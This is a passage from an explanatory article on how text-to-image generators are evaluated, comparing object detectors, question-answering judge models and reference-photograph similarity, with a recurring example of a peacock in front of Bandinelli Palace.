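Without the extra words, scores fell by 43 percent for counting, 57 percent for attributes and 76 percent for positions, because the detector often missed objects when given only the prompt's own words.

Pramanik and colleagues inspected 24,012 YOLO-E detections by hand and found 96.6 percent correct. They didn't measure how many objects YOLO-E missed, and missed objects were the error that hurt GenEval most.

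Agreement with people was still poor. Four annotators rated 500 pictures from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the prompt. The correlation with SANEval's scores was 0.222, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. GenEval's was −0.030 on the same pictures, all of which showed objects on its detector's short list of labels, so the limits of that list can't explain the result. SANEval's lead also depends on rounding. Pramanik and colleagues had rounded the average of the four ratings to a whole number, and without rounding the correlation was only 0.104. The annotators agreed closely with one another, so the ratings were probably not the problem.

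Mun and colleagues found much the same pattern in their own checker, which relies mainly on a newer open-vocabulary detector, SAM 3. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed 1,000 of the checker's decisions. When the checker marked a requirement as met, it was right 92 percent of the time, but it confirmed only 62 percent of the requirements that the picture met. The checks were still useful. When Mun and colleagues replaced them with a judge model that examined the whole picture, the share of prompts their method satisfied on GenEval 2 fell from 71 to 64 percent.

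### Things that must not be there

If a detector overlooks a car, it wrongly fails an image whose prompt asked for one, but wrongly passes an image whose prompt forbade cars, as in "a street with no cars".

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tests a related kind of prompt, in which every named object must appear but without some attribute or relation. For "a non-wooden bench", a generator can't pass by leaving out the bench. The benchmark has 4,800 prompts, and its checker combines four recent models: one detects objects, one refines their outlines, one classifies colours and materials, and one estimates depth (how far each part of the scene is from the viewer). The checker treats an object as present at a confidence of 0.03, a tenth of GenEval's threshold, so it should miss fewer objects.

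On 600 pictures, each labeled by three people, the checker's kappa with the majority was 0.72, while a single annotator's kappa with the other two was 0.66. Of eight judge models, only Qwen3-VL-32B did better, at 0.74, and it is about 26 times as large as the checker. The judge models' kappa fell by between 0.01 and 0.19 when a question asked whether the bench was "non-wooden" instead of wooden. The checker avoids this problem because it uses no questions. Its kappa may be slightly too high, though, because Elfatairy and colleagues tuned some of its thresholds on 140 of the same 600 pictures.

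This agreement is far better than SANEval's. One reason may be that this study's annotators answered narrow yes-or-no questions about each object and statement, which are close to what the checker computes, while SANEval's annotators gave a general rating.

The generators did badly on these prompts. They drew an object in a requested colour 85 percent of the time, but avoided a forbidden colour only 31 percent of the time. Across all the prompts, 41.5 percent of the failed statements failed because the picture showed what the prompt ruled out.

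### The peacock and the palace

The prompt "A peacock in front of Bandinelli Palace" needs two things that GenEval lacks, labels beyond COCO's 80 and a way to judge depth. SANEval has the labels but compares only the positions of boxes on the flat picture, so it can't distinguish "in front of" from "behind". The checker in *NegT2IBench* estimates depth but uses COCO's labels. A program that combined an open-vocabulary detector with a depth model should give roughly these results:

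| Picture | Peacock found? | Palace found? | Peacock nearer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | probably | yes | probably passes |
| Bandinelli Palace, no peacock | no | probably | – | fails |
| Peacock behind Bandinelli Palace | yes | probably | no | fails |
| Peacock in front of a generic palace | yes | yes | yes | passes |
| Peacock in front of Korniakt Palace | yes | probably | yes | probably passes |

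The peacock is easy to detect because few things share its distinctive shape. Its feathers could cause the same trouble as the zebra's stripes, but current generators rarely draw a shapeless blob instead of a bird. The depth check should also work if the peacock stands well clear of the building, but it is less reliable when two objects are at a similar distance. In *NegT2IBench*, more than half of the passes on forbidden depth relations occurred only because the checker couldn't tell which object was nearer.

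The palace is harder to check because the detector may label the real townhouse "house" or "building", and a program that requires "palace" would then fail the correct picture. If the program also accepts "building", as it probably would with SANEval's added words, the correct picture passes, but so does a picture of a peacock in front of an office block.

Searching for the full name doesn't solve this. YOLO-E will accept "Bandinelli Palace" as a query, but unless it has learned from labelled pictures of that building, it can probably respond only to the word "palace". Adding related words makes the problem worse because they broaden the query from one building to a category, which Korniakt Palace fits as well as Bandinelli Palace does. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that matching through a broad label doesn't establish which particular thing a picture shows. The detector can still outline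 the building, which marks the part of the picture to compare with a photograph of the real one.

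## Does it work better to ask a model questions about the image?

A detector can check only what its labels and rules cover, such as the number of apples or the position of a suitcase. A judge model accepts questions in ordinary English, so it can also check whether a dog is wet or a sign is legible. Several metrics use judge models this way, but they differ in who writes the questions, how many there are, and how the answers are turned into a score.

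### Questions written by a language model

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, have a language model write the questions. Their method works like this:

1. GPT-3 reads the prompt, lists its elements and writes two questions for each. For "A photo of three dogs", it asks "are there three dogs?", with the answer yes, and "how many dogs are there?", with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4.
2. Another language model answers the questions from the prompt alone. The program drops any question on which the two models disagree.
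3. A judge model answers the remaining questions by looking at the picture.
4. The score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

As a formula:

TIFA = (1/N) × Σ 1[judge's answer to question i = expected answer to question i]

N is the number of questions, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

People rated 800 images from five generators on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well they matched their prompts. TIFA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with these ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore.

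The score depends on which model answers the questions. Hu, Liu and colleagues had people answer 1,029 of the questions and compared five models' answers with theirs. The best model, mPLUG, matched the human answers 84.5 percent of the time, and the worst 76.1 percent. mPLUG's TIFA scores were also closer than the worst model's to the scores that the human answers would have produced.

mPLUG caused fewer than a quarter of the wrong answers, and the generators caused the rest. The judge's share grows as generators make fewer mistakes, as it did with GenEval's detector.

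### Skipping questions about missing things

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, point out several problems with such questions. Some cover two things at once. If the answer to "is there a blue motorcycle?" is no, the motorcycle may be missing or may be red. Others repeat an earlier question, which gives that part of the prompt extra weight. The judge's answers can also be contradictory, for example that there is no motorcycle and that the motorcycle is blue.

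The DSG method breaks the prompt into *atoms*, which are objects, attributes, counts or relations that one can check separately. It is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on the meaning of sentences inspired it. A language model lists the atoms, writes a yes-or-no question for each, and records which questions depend on which others. If the answer to a question is no, the program skips every question that depends on it.

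Leaving the name aside, "A peacock in front of Bandinelli Palace" has three atoms:

- Is there a peacock?
- Is there a palace?
- Is the peacock in front of the palace? (This depends on both of the others.)

For the picture of Bandinelli Palace with no peacock, a careless judge might answer no, yes and yes, which gives 2/3. DSG skips the last question, so the picture scores 1/3 if a skipped question counts as failed, or 1/2 if it is left out of the average.

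On a sample of 30 prompts, experts judged that 96.5 percent of DSG's questions were about only one thing, compared with 78.5 percent of TIFA's. They found 97.5 percent of DSG's questions free of duplicates, compared with 65.4 percent of TIFA's.

Better questions didn't always produce a better score. With PaLI as the judge, the correlation with human ratings was 0.57 for DSG's questions and 0.43 for TIFA's. With InstructBLIP, it was 0.44 for DSG's and 0.46 for TIFA's. In the same comparison, TIFA's questions with mPLUG as the judge had a correlation of only 0.35, although Hu, Liu and colleagues had reported 0.60 for that combination on the same 160 prompts and five generators. Correlations from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

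Cho and colleagues also checked PaLI's individual answers against human ones on a larger set of 1,060 prompts. The two sets of answers matched 83 percent of the time on whether something was present and 84 percent on colours, but only 67 percent on counts and 14 percent on lettering. PaLI also scored the generators too high, at about 80 percent on average, compared with about 60 percent from people.

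### One question about the whole prompt

VQAScore, from Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, does without separate questions. It puts the whole prompt into one:

VQAScore = P("Yes" | picture, "Does this figure show '[prompt]'? Please answer yes or no.")

A model that writes text assigns a probability to every possible next word. VQAScore uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, so if the judge model gives "Yes" a probability of 70 percent, the image scores 0.7. TIFA would record only the most likely answer, without its probability.

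VQAScore also avoids CLIPScore's main weakness, because its model processes the question and the image together instead of comparing separate embeddings. *Evaluating Attribute Confusion in Fashion Text-to-Image Generation* (Liu, Girella and colleagues, 2025) tested this by swapping attributes in descriptions of outfits, so that "a dotted dress and a striped shirt" became "a striped dress and a dotted shirt". CLIPScore was higher for the wrong description in 46.1 percent of cases, close to chance, and VQAScore in 4.62 percent. The test was probably small, since these percentages correspond to 30 and 3 failures in 65 cases.

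If a metric asks only one question about an image, a low score doesn't show what went wrong. Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) add in *EvalMuse-40K* that a single question works poorly for fine details. They also criticise the alternative of having a language model write the questions, because those questions can stray from the prompt.

### One question per atom, with probabilities

Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues built for GenEval 2, asks one question about each atom, as DSG does, and records the probability of the expected answer, as VQAScore does. A program writes the prompt and the questions from the same templates, so the questions can't stray from the prompt. Users' own prompts don't come from templates, so a language model still has to write the questions for them.

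The probabilities p₁ to p_N become a single score in one of two ways:

- Arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N
- Geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose the picture shows the peacock behind the palace. The judge gives 0.98 for the peacock, 0.95 for the palace and 0.10 for "in front of". The arithmetic mean is 2.03 ÷ 3, or 0.68, which matches the fact that about two thirds of the prompt is right. The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.0931, or 0.45, because one very low factor makes the whole product small.

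The arithmetic mean is useful for finding out how much of each prompt a generator usually gets right, but it hides a single serious error. Three doubtful answers of 0.68 would give the same arithmetic mean as two near-certain successes and one clear failure. The geometric mean separates these cases, because it is 0.68 for the first and 0.45 for the second. Identifying which atom failed requires the list of probabilities.

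The geometric mean also penalizes a single low score less as prompts get longer. With nine answers of 0.98 and one of 0.10, it is 0.78, although the picture is just as wrong as before. The plain product would be 0.08.

### Most of the atoms, few whole prompts

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from 3 to 10 atoms. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five atoms: the number, the colour, the two animals and the action. The vocabulary covers 40 objects (half of them not in COCO), 18 attributes, nine relations and counts from two to seven. The relations include "in front of" and "behind", which the original GenEval lacked.

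For half of the benchmark, human annotators used a checklist to mark which atoms each image got right. An image satisfied its prompt only if it got every atom right. Qwen-Image did best, getting 85.3 percent of atoms right but satisfying only 35.8 percent of prompts.

This looks like a sign that generators can draw the parts but can't combine them. A gap of this size would appear even if every atom failed independently, though. If each atom is right with probability 0.853, a prompt with three atoms is entirely right with probability 0.853³, or 62 percent, and one with ten atoms with probability 0.853¹⁰, or 20 percent. Averaged over the eight lengths, the result is 38 percent. The same calculation comes close for the other recent generators:

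| Generator (rewritten prompts) | Atoms right | Whole prompts right | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 85.3% | 35.8% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 32.3% | 35.8% |
| Flux.1-dev | 80.4% | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Bagel | 76.8% | 22.3% | 21.5% |

So most of the gap comes from errors accumulating across atoms. The calculation is rough because some atoms are harder than others. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99 percent of the time but put them in the right positions only 60 percent of the time. The longest prompts may also be harder than you would expect from their individual atoms. Kamath and colleagues report that the four generators in the table averaged close to zero success on these prompts. If errors were independent, about a tenth of the pictures would be correct.

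To compare the metrics, Kamath and colleagues measured how well each one separates pictures that people judged entirely right from the others. They used AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right picture scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50 percent and a perfect metric 100. With Qwen3-VL as the judge in every case, the results were:

| Metric | AUROC |
|---|---|
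| TIFA | 91.6 |
| VQAScore | 92.4 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 93.0 |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | 94.5 |

Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean puts 5.5 percent of such pairs in the wrong order, and VQAScore 7.6 percent. This is a modest improvement, and all four AUROC results are high. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a metric can do well on it and still give misleading values. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image without rewritten prompts, the geometric mean averaged 44.6 percent, while people found 31.0 percent of the pictures entirely right. The arithmetic mean was much closer to the human result for atoms, at 82.8 percent against 84.4 percent.

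*DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju et al., 2026) compared the methods on other collections of human ratings, mostly using each metric's published results or its official model. On the six collections where it reports both methods, GenEval 2's Soft-TIFA had a higher rank correlation than VQAScore on four and a lower one on two. The methods may have used different judges, which could explain some of Soft-TIFA's advantage. Both did far better than CLIPScore, whose correlation never exceeded 0.30.

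### Why VQAScore goes out of date

VQAScore replaces GenEval's detector with a much more flexible model, but it is still subject to benchmark drift. Kamath and colleagues computed it with three generations of judge, Qwen2-VL (August 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) and Qwen3-VL (September 2025). Each judge's scores matched human judgments well for generators released before it, but less and less well for those released afterwards.

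The likely cause is that developers train a judge on the pictures that exist at the time, and newer generators produce pictures with different styles, compositions and mistakes. The decline depended on when each judge came out. If it happened simply because newer generators make subtler errors, the three judges should have started to fail on the same generators.

Soft-TIFA declined less with the same judges. Kamath and colleagues suggest that narrow questions make a judge less sensitive to unfamiliar pictures. This is plausible, since "is there a flamingo?" is much easier to answer than whether the whole scene is correct, but the experiment doesn't prove it. They warn that Soft-TIFA may also drift over a longer period. Replacing the judge regularly would help, although scores from different judges aren't directly comparable. They also advise against closed models such as GPT-4o, because the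 provider can change or withdraw the model, making old scores impossible to reproduce.

### How often the judge is wrong

More recent judges are better, but they still make many mistakes. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge. For each image, the model receives the prompt and a list of points to check, with a description of each, and returns a yes or no with a reason for every point. To test this judge, five people independently checked 1,200 such points, and their majority vote served as the right answer.

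Gemini agreed with the majority on 86 percent of the points, while a single person agreed with the majority of the other four about 95 percent of the time.

The 86 percent figure overstates how well Gemini judges images, because most of the points were correct in the pictures. According to the published scores, people passed 992 of the 1,200 points and failed 208, so a program that always answered yes would agree with them 83 percent of the time. Gemini wrongly failed 95 points and wrongly passed 73, which means it missed about a third of the 208 errors that people found.

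Wang, Li and colleagues sorted the 168 disagreements by cause:

| Main cause | Judge too strict | Judge too lenient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several conditions or a logical combination | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| Unclear position, relation or action | 22 | 19 | 41 |
| Borderline visual evidence | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Lettering | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Subjective or vague criterion | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| All | 95 | 73 | 168 |

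The largest group contains points that combine several conditions, which is a reason to ask about one condition at a time. The next largest includes unclear cases, such as whether a peacock is in front of a palace.

Splitting the prompt also gives the model more chances to reject a good picture. Gemini wrongly failed 9.6 percent of the points that people accepted. If such mistakes were independent, a rule that fails a picture after a single no would pass only about 36 percent of flawless pictures for a ten-atom prompt. Averaging probabilities reduces this problem, because a hesitant wrong answer lowers the score less than a confident one.

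The errors mattered much less for comparing generators. Gemini ranked ten of them in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.96 and the same top three. An older open judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, agreed with people on only 76 percent of points, fewer than if it had always answered yes, but its ranking still had a correlation of 0.90. Human scores for the generators ranged widely, from 61 to 94 percent, and many individual errors cancel out over 120 points per generator. So a judge can rank generators well and still be unreliable on a single picture.

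A better judge helps only a little here. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 agreed with people on 87 percent of the same points, one percentage point more than Gemini.

### Asking about less at a time

Some questions are too hard for a judge to answer at a glance, so in *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng first mark the evidence on the picture. To count dice, for example, the program draws a box around each one, and the judge checks whether each box really contains a die. If not, the program draws the boxes again, up to a fixed number of tries. Ordinary code then counts the boxes or adds up the numbers on the dice.

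They compared this procedure, which they call grounding, with asking the judge directly on 117 hard questions that need grounding. The judge gave the same answer as humans on 80 of them (68.4 percent) when asked directly and on 107 (91.5 percent) with grounding. Changing the judge made little difference. On their full set of 365 questions, any two of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 gave the same result more than 96 percent of the time.

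The procedure needs many calls to the judge, an average of 59.5 for each picture. It also leaves out a task if the marking never succeeds. This happens more often with weaker generators, whose objects are harder to locate, so their published scores may leave out some of their worst pictures.

People also agree more when they judge one thing at a time. Liu and colleagues had annotators judge 250 generated pictures of outfits. On average, 63.5 percent of annotators chose the most popular answer when rating from 1 to 5 how well a picture matched its whole description, compared with 93.2 percent when answering yes-or-no questions about a single garment, such as "Is the blazer floral?"

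Some of this difference comes from the number of possible answers. If three people answered at random, an average of 75 percent would choose the most popular answer when there were two options, but only 52 percent when there were five. The improvement of about 30 points is larger than this 23-point gap, which suggests that a low correlation with whole-image ratings is partly due to the ratings themselves.

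Liu and colleagues turned the idea into an automatic metric. For each garment, a program finds its outline, blurs everything outside it, crops the picture and asks the judge about that garment alone. It also asks whether an attribute has ended up in the wrong place. For a floral blazer with gold trousers, for example, it asks "Is the blazer gold?", and the right answer is no. The metric's rank correlation with the human answers was 0.82, compared with 0.70 for VQAScore. The comparison favours the new metric somewhat, because the people had answered the same kind of question.

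The same cropping could help with buildings. A judge shown only the façade can examine the windows and stonework in more detail, without the peacock affecting its answers.

### Full marks for the wrong palace

The three questions about the peacock prompt give these results if the judge makes no mistakes and skipped questions count as failed:

| Picture | Peacock? | Palace? | Peacock in front? | Score |
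|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Bandinelli Palace, no peacock | no | yes | skipped | 1/3 |
| Peacock behind Bandinelli Palace | yes | yes | no | 2/3 |
| Peacock in front of a generic palace | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Peacock in front of Korniakt Palace | yes | yes | yes | 1 |

Asked "Is there a palace?", the judge is right to say yes to both wrong palaces. The question has lost the name.

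A model can judge whether an image shows Bandinelli Palace only if it knows what the building looks like, and the prompt doesn't tell it. TIFA could ask "Is this Bandinelli Palace?", since its question generator already treats named entities as elements of the prompt. The filter in its second step would probably keep the question because the prompt contains the answer. VQAScore includes the name in its question automatically. Both methods still depend on the judge model's knowledge of the building.

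A model used as a judge may answer yes even when it can't recognise what is shown. Cho and colleagues found that when they asked PaLI whether the text in an image had a particular wording, it nearly always answered yes as long as the image contained some text. A judge that treats buildings the same way would accept any historic façade as Bandinelli Palace. Newer judges recognise more things and read lettering much better, but these tests don't measure how they respond to a building that was missing from their training data.

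Tests of question-based metrics can't easily measure how well they judge named entities, because the human annotators often don't know the answer either. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected more than 100,000 annotations and found that some prompts were hard to judge because they required special knowledge. Their example is a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, on a shelf. For part of their analysis they kept only the prompts on which annotators agreed well, about 1,250 of 2,000, and they acknowledge that this removes some potentially meaningful ones. Prompts that name a little-known building are likely to be removed too.

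## How can a metric tell a named entity from a lookalike?

The name "Bandinelli Palace" doesn't describe the spacing of the windows, the carving around them or the colour of the stone, and a judge model may never have learned these details. A reference image shows them, and the metric then has to determine whether the reference and the generated image show the same building.

### What a generator knows from the name

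Image generators often lack the same details. A generator receives the name only through its text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into the numbers that guide the drawing. Ozaki and colleagues tested how well these encoders know landmarks and paintings. They took 5,009 descriptions of entities and had GPT-5 rewrite them so that they no longer contained the entity's name. Then they checked whether an encoder's embeddings matched each description to the right entity. These are the results for landmarks:

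| Text encoder | Right entity ranked first | Right entity among the first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP in Dreamlike and in FLUX | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| T5 in PixArt | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| T5 in FLUX | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| CLIP-G in Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen language model in Qwen-Image | 0.9% | 13.0% |
| T5 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1.2% | 16.7% |
| CLIP-L in Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 19.0% | 76.5% |
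| SimCSE, a model for comparing sentences | 30.6% | 80.9% |

If each search covered all 5,009 entities, random guessing would put the right entity in the top 100 about 2 percent of the time. Most of the generators' encoders did only somewhat better.

The one good result among them was Stable Diffusion 3.5's 19 percent. Dreamlike and FLUX appear to use the same CLIP network, so the difference probably comes from how the test extracted the embedding from each system. The test also compares text with text. A generator might draw the Taj Mahal correctly from its name even if its encoder can't match the name to a description of a white marble tomb.

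Still, missing knowledge seems to be part of the problem. Ozaki and colleagues' method, TextTIGER, looks up a description of each named entity, has a language model shorten it, and adds the result to the prompt. The added text consistently made pictures more similar to a reference photograph for entities that the encoder had failed to match. For entities it had matched, similarity rose only slightly and sometimes fell.

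### How *KITTEN* collects human ratings

*KITTEN*, the source of the peacock prompt, gives raters photographs. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of California, Merced, released it as a preprint in 2024 and published a journal version in January 2026. It covers 322 entities in eight domains: aircraft, vehicles, flowers, insects, plants, landmarks, cuisine and sport. Applying each domain's 20 prompt templates to its entities gives 6,440 prompts. Some ask only for a photo of the entity, while others ask for it in a particular place, combined with another object, in a different style or made from a different material.

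The *KITTEN Benchmark* documentation (2026) describes two separate sets of photographs for each entity, with up to ten as input for generators that accept photographs and up to five for evaluating the results. Because the sets are separate, a generator can't score well just by copying the photographs used for scoring. The benchmark excludes people for ethical and privacy reasons.

Five raters see each generated picture with its prompt and reference images, and may search the web. They rate how faithfully the picture represents the entity, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). In a separate yes-or-no question, they judge whether it shows everything else in the prompt. The instructions tell them to ignore differences that don't affect identification, such as the angle of a car.

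On the yes-or-no question, at least four of the five raters agreed for 75 percent of pictures, and all five agreed for 44 percent. Random answers would give 38 and 6 percent. Ratings of the entity varied more. Cohen's kappa between pairs of raters averaged only 0.25, although that may be partly because the usual form of kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as the same size of disagreement as a 1 against a 5. The standard deviation among the five ratings of a picture averaged 0.74, so their mean has a standard error of about 0.33, and a small difference between two pictures' average ratings doesn't mean much.

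*T2I-FactualBench* (2024) criticises *KITTEN* for relying on fixed templates for its prompts. Its more serious criticism is that HEIM, a broad evaluation of image models, tests very few real entities and grades them with CLIPScore.

### Better palaces and missing peacocks

The preprint compares four text-only generators with three that also use reference photographs. The shares of pictures that followed the prompt are all consistent with 256 rated pictures per generator, or 32 per domain.

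| Generator | Uses photographs? | Faithfulness to the entity (1–5) | Followed the rest of the prompt | Faithfulness, landmarks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | no | 2.51 | 72.2% | 1.95 |
| Flux | no | 2.74 | 76.9% | 1.77 |
| Imagen | no | 2.82 | 72.2% | 2.11 |
| Imagen 3 | no | 3.17 | 83.6% | 2.31 |
| Custom Diffusion | yes | 2.90 | 69.5% | 3.02 |
| DreamBooth | yes | 3.08 | 73.8% | 3.06 |
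| Instruct-Imagen | yes | 4.22 | 46.5% | 4.06 |

Instruct-Imagen, which takes photographs as part of its input, scored far higher than Imagen for drawing the entity accurately, but it followed the rest of the prompt much less often. It followed all the plain prompts, such as "photo of a Hot and sour soup", but only 58.9 percent of those that combined the entity with something else and 20.4 percent of those that changed the entity's material. The model relies too heavily on its photographs and doesn't make the changes the prompt asks for. Given the peacock prompt, it might draw an accurate Bandinelli Palace and leave out the bird.

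Using photographs doesn't always have this drawback. DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion start from Stable Diffusion and train it further on ten photographs of each entity, which takes about 20 minutes per entity. DreamBooth scored higher than Stable Diffusion on both ratings, though by only 1.6 points for following the prompt.

The averages don't show how often a generator got everything right in one picture. That share was at most 46.5 percent for Instruct-Imagen and at most 83.6 percent, probably much less, for Imagen 3. An average faithfulness of 3.17 could come from many excellent pictures and many bad ones, or from mostly mediocre ones.

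Image generators have improved since the preprint, so these scores are out of date. The journal version of *KITTEN* adds unified models, in which one system both interprets and generates images, and reports that they also fail to draw entities' details accurately.

### The effect of rarity

The benchmark favours little-known entities. In any domain with more than 50 candidates, it excludes those with many Wikipedia clicks and includes 50 of the rest, chosen at random. Flowers, sports and dishes had fewer candidates, so famous ones could stay. Imagen 3 averaged 4.26 for dishes and 4.04 for sports, but 2.31 for landmarks, 1.98 for plants and 1.63 for insects.

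This pattern suggests that generators do worse on rare entities, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rarity because the domains also differ in difficulty. Guacamole has fewer details to get wrong than a Renaissance façade, and a picture of snowboarding doesn't have to show a particular snowboarder. Comparing famous landmarks with obscure ones would be a cleaner test.

Reference photographs helped most in the domains where Stable Diffusion was weaker. DreamBooth raised its faithfulness rating for landmarks from 1.95 to 3.06, but slightly lowered it for dishes and sports. Custom Diffusion lowered the rating for sports from 3.02 to 2.10. *KITTEN* suggests that Stable Diffusion had already learned these subjects well and that further training on a few pictures damaged what it had learned.

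In an older test, Chen et al. (2023) found much the same. *Re-Imagen* introduced a generator that searches for relevant pictures before producing its own, and tested it on entities ranging from frequent to rare. People judged the generator's pictures about as realistic as those of the best earlier models but significantly more faithful, especially for less frequent entities. The problem entities the paper names include the Chortai, a breed of dog, and picarones, a food.

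Newer generators don't necessarily depict rare entities more accurately. Flux beat Stable Diffusion overall, but people rated it lower for insects, landmarks and plants. A general quality score could therefore improve while pictures of townhouses in Lviv get worse.

### Similarity to a photograph

A program can compare a generated picture with a photograph by computing an embedding of each with the same network, usually CLIP's image network or DINOv2, and taking their cosine similarity. This is CLIPScore's calculation with a photograph in place of the text, and without the scaling. A judge model can also make the comparison. *KITTEN* gives GPT-4o-mini the prompt, the photographs and the generated picture, and asks for a rating on the scale that the human raters used. It asks about the rest of the prompt separately, without the photographs.

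The table shows the Pearson correlation between each score and the matching human rating.

| Automatic score | Matching human rating | Average over domains | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, picture and prompt | following the prompt | 0.337 | −0.299 |
| CLIP, picture and photographs | faithfulness to the entity | 0.239 | 0.356 |
| DINOv2, picture and photographs | faithfulness to the entity | 0.510 | 0.680 |
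| Judge, picture and prompt | following the prompt | 0.618 | 0.790 |
| Judge, picture and photographs | faithfulness to the entity | 0.703 | 0.742 |

The judge's average for faithfulness is slightly uncertain because the seven domains listed in the preprint average 0.67, not 0.703. The judge is ahead of DINOv2 with either figure. It was weakest on vehicles and aircraft, at about 0.47 on each.

CLIP does badly at comparing generated images with photographs partly because it gives high similarities to images that people consider wrong. People rated the faithfulness of Flux's insects 1.44 on average, close to the bottom of the scale, but the images' CLIP similarity with photographs of the right insect was 0.61. Instruct-Imagen's insects, which people rated 3.78, had a similarity of 0.81. DINOv2 gave similarities of 0.15 and 0.53, a much wider gap between the bad images and the good ones.

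DINOv2 ranks the seven generators in the same order as people did, except that it puts DreamBooth ahead of Imagen 3. The judge also differs from people on just one pair, putting Stable Diffusion ahead of Flux. As with judges that check ordinary objects, ranking generators well doesn't make DINOv2 or the judge reliable on a single picture.

### The entity or the viewpoint?

A photograph of Bandinelli Palace records the building along with the camera angle, the light, the weather and whatever was in the square. An embedding can reflect all of these, so two pictures may have similar embeddings because they show the same building or because they show different buildings from the same angle.

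The problem appears in the simplified model from the discussion of CLIPScore, where an embedding is the sum of one direction for each visible feature. The reference photograph shows the front of Bandinelli Palace with no peacock, so its embedding is palace + Bandinelli details + front view. A correct picture from the same angle has those three features plus a peacock, so its similarity to the photograph is 3 ÷ (√3 × √4), or 0.87.

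The table extends this to the four wrong pictures, all front views, and to a correct picture from the side. The last two columns show the effect of adding a side photograph of Bandinelli Palace, or of comparing the picture with Korniakt Palace instead.

| Picture | Bandinelli Palace, front photograph | Bandinelli Palace, better of front and side photographs | Korniakt Palace, front photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
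| Correct, from the front | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Correct, from the side | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Bandinelli Palace, no peacock | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Peacock behind Bandinelli Palace | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Peacock in front of a generic palace | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Peacock in front of Korniakt Palace | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.87 |

With one photograph, the correct palace seen from the side has the same similarity as Korniakt Palace seen from the front. Adding the side photograph separates them. The picture without a peacock scores highest in both comparisons with Bandinelli Palace because the photographs don't contain a peacock, which is a good reason to crop the picture to the building before comparing it.

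Comparing the picture with photographs of both buildings also helps. Every picture of Bandinelli Palace is closer to the photograph of Bandinelli Palace than to the one of Korniakt Palace, even when it shows the side of the building. The generic palace is equally close to both. This works only if someone has collected photographs of likely lookalikes. Also, real embeddings aren't such simple sums.

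There is some evidence that extra objects lower similarity scores in practice. In *KITTEN*, people rated Imagen 3's entities almost equally faithful in prompts that combined the entity with something else (2.78) and prompts that changed the style (2.79), but DINOv2's similarity with the photographs was 0.317 for the combined prompts and 0.403 for the style prompts. With Flux, people rated the entities more faithful in combinations (2.67 against 2.32), but DINOv2 again gave combinations the lower score. The second object probably caused much of the difference in DINOv2's scores. The peacock prompt is also a combination, so DINOv2 might penalise a generator for drawing the peacock.

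### A forest that scored 3 and then 85

The evaluation of TextTIGER has changed a lot since its first version. In 2025, Ozaki and colleagues graded it with the Inception Score, FID and CLIPScore, along with CLIP similarity between pictures. The effect on Stable Diffusion 3.5, with summaries by one of the language models, was small:

| Score (2025 version) | Caption only | With summary |
|---|---|---|
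| Inception Score | 24.03 | 24.39 |
| FID (lower is better) | 39.17 | 38.30 |
| CLIPScore | 31.32 | 31.99 |
| CLIP similarity with the real picture | 69.96 | 70.34 |

These numbers are weak evidence of whether the generator drew the right river or building. The current version, from 2026, uses new collections of landmarks and paintings and adds DINO similarity and three judge models. On the paintings, the same type of summary raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's DINO similarity from 30.5 to 38.3, on a scale where 100 means identical embeddings.

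The most striking example is Białowieża Forest. Given only the caption, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a generic forest, and the image's similarity to the reference photograph was 3.12. With a summary in the prompt, the similarity rose to 85.12, and the three judges' ratings rose from 2, 2 and 1 to 4, 4 and 3.

The judges support the claim that the new picture is better, but a forest is a difficult case for a similarity score. Unlike a building, it has no façade that every photograph should show, so two real photographs from different parts of Białowieża could look quite different. A score of 3.12 might be normal for a correct picture, and 85.12 could come from similar trees, light and framing. Ozaki and colleagues describe the improvement as a closer match in "atmosphere and composition".

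The score is also surprisingly high, given that Stable Diffusion had only text to work from. Instruct-Imagen had real photographs, and its average DINOv2 similarity for landmarks in *KITTEN* was 0.545, or 54.5 on this scale. The comparison is loose because the photographs were different and one example can be far from average. Scoring several other real photographs of the forest against the reference would show what score to expect from a correct picture.

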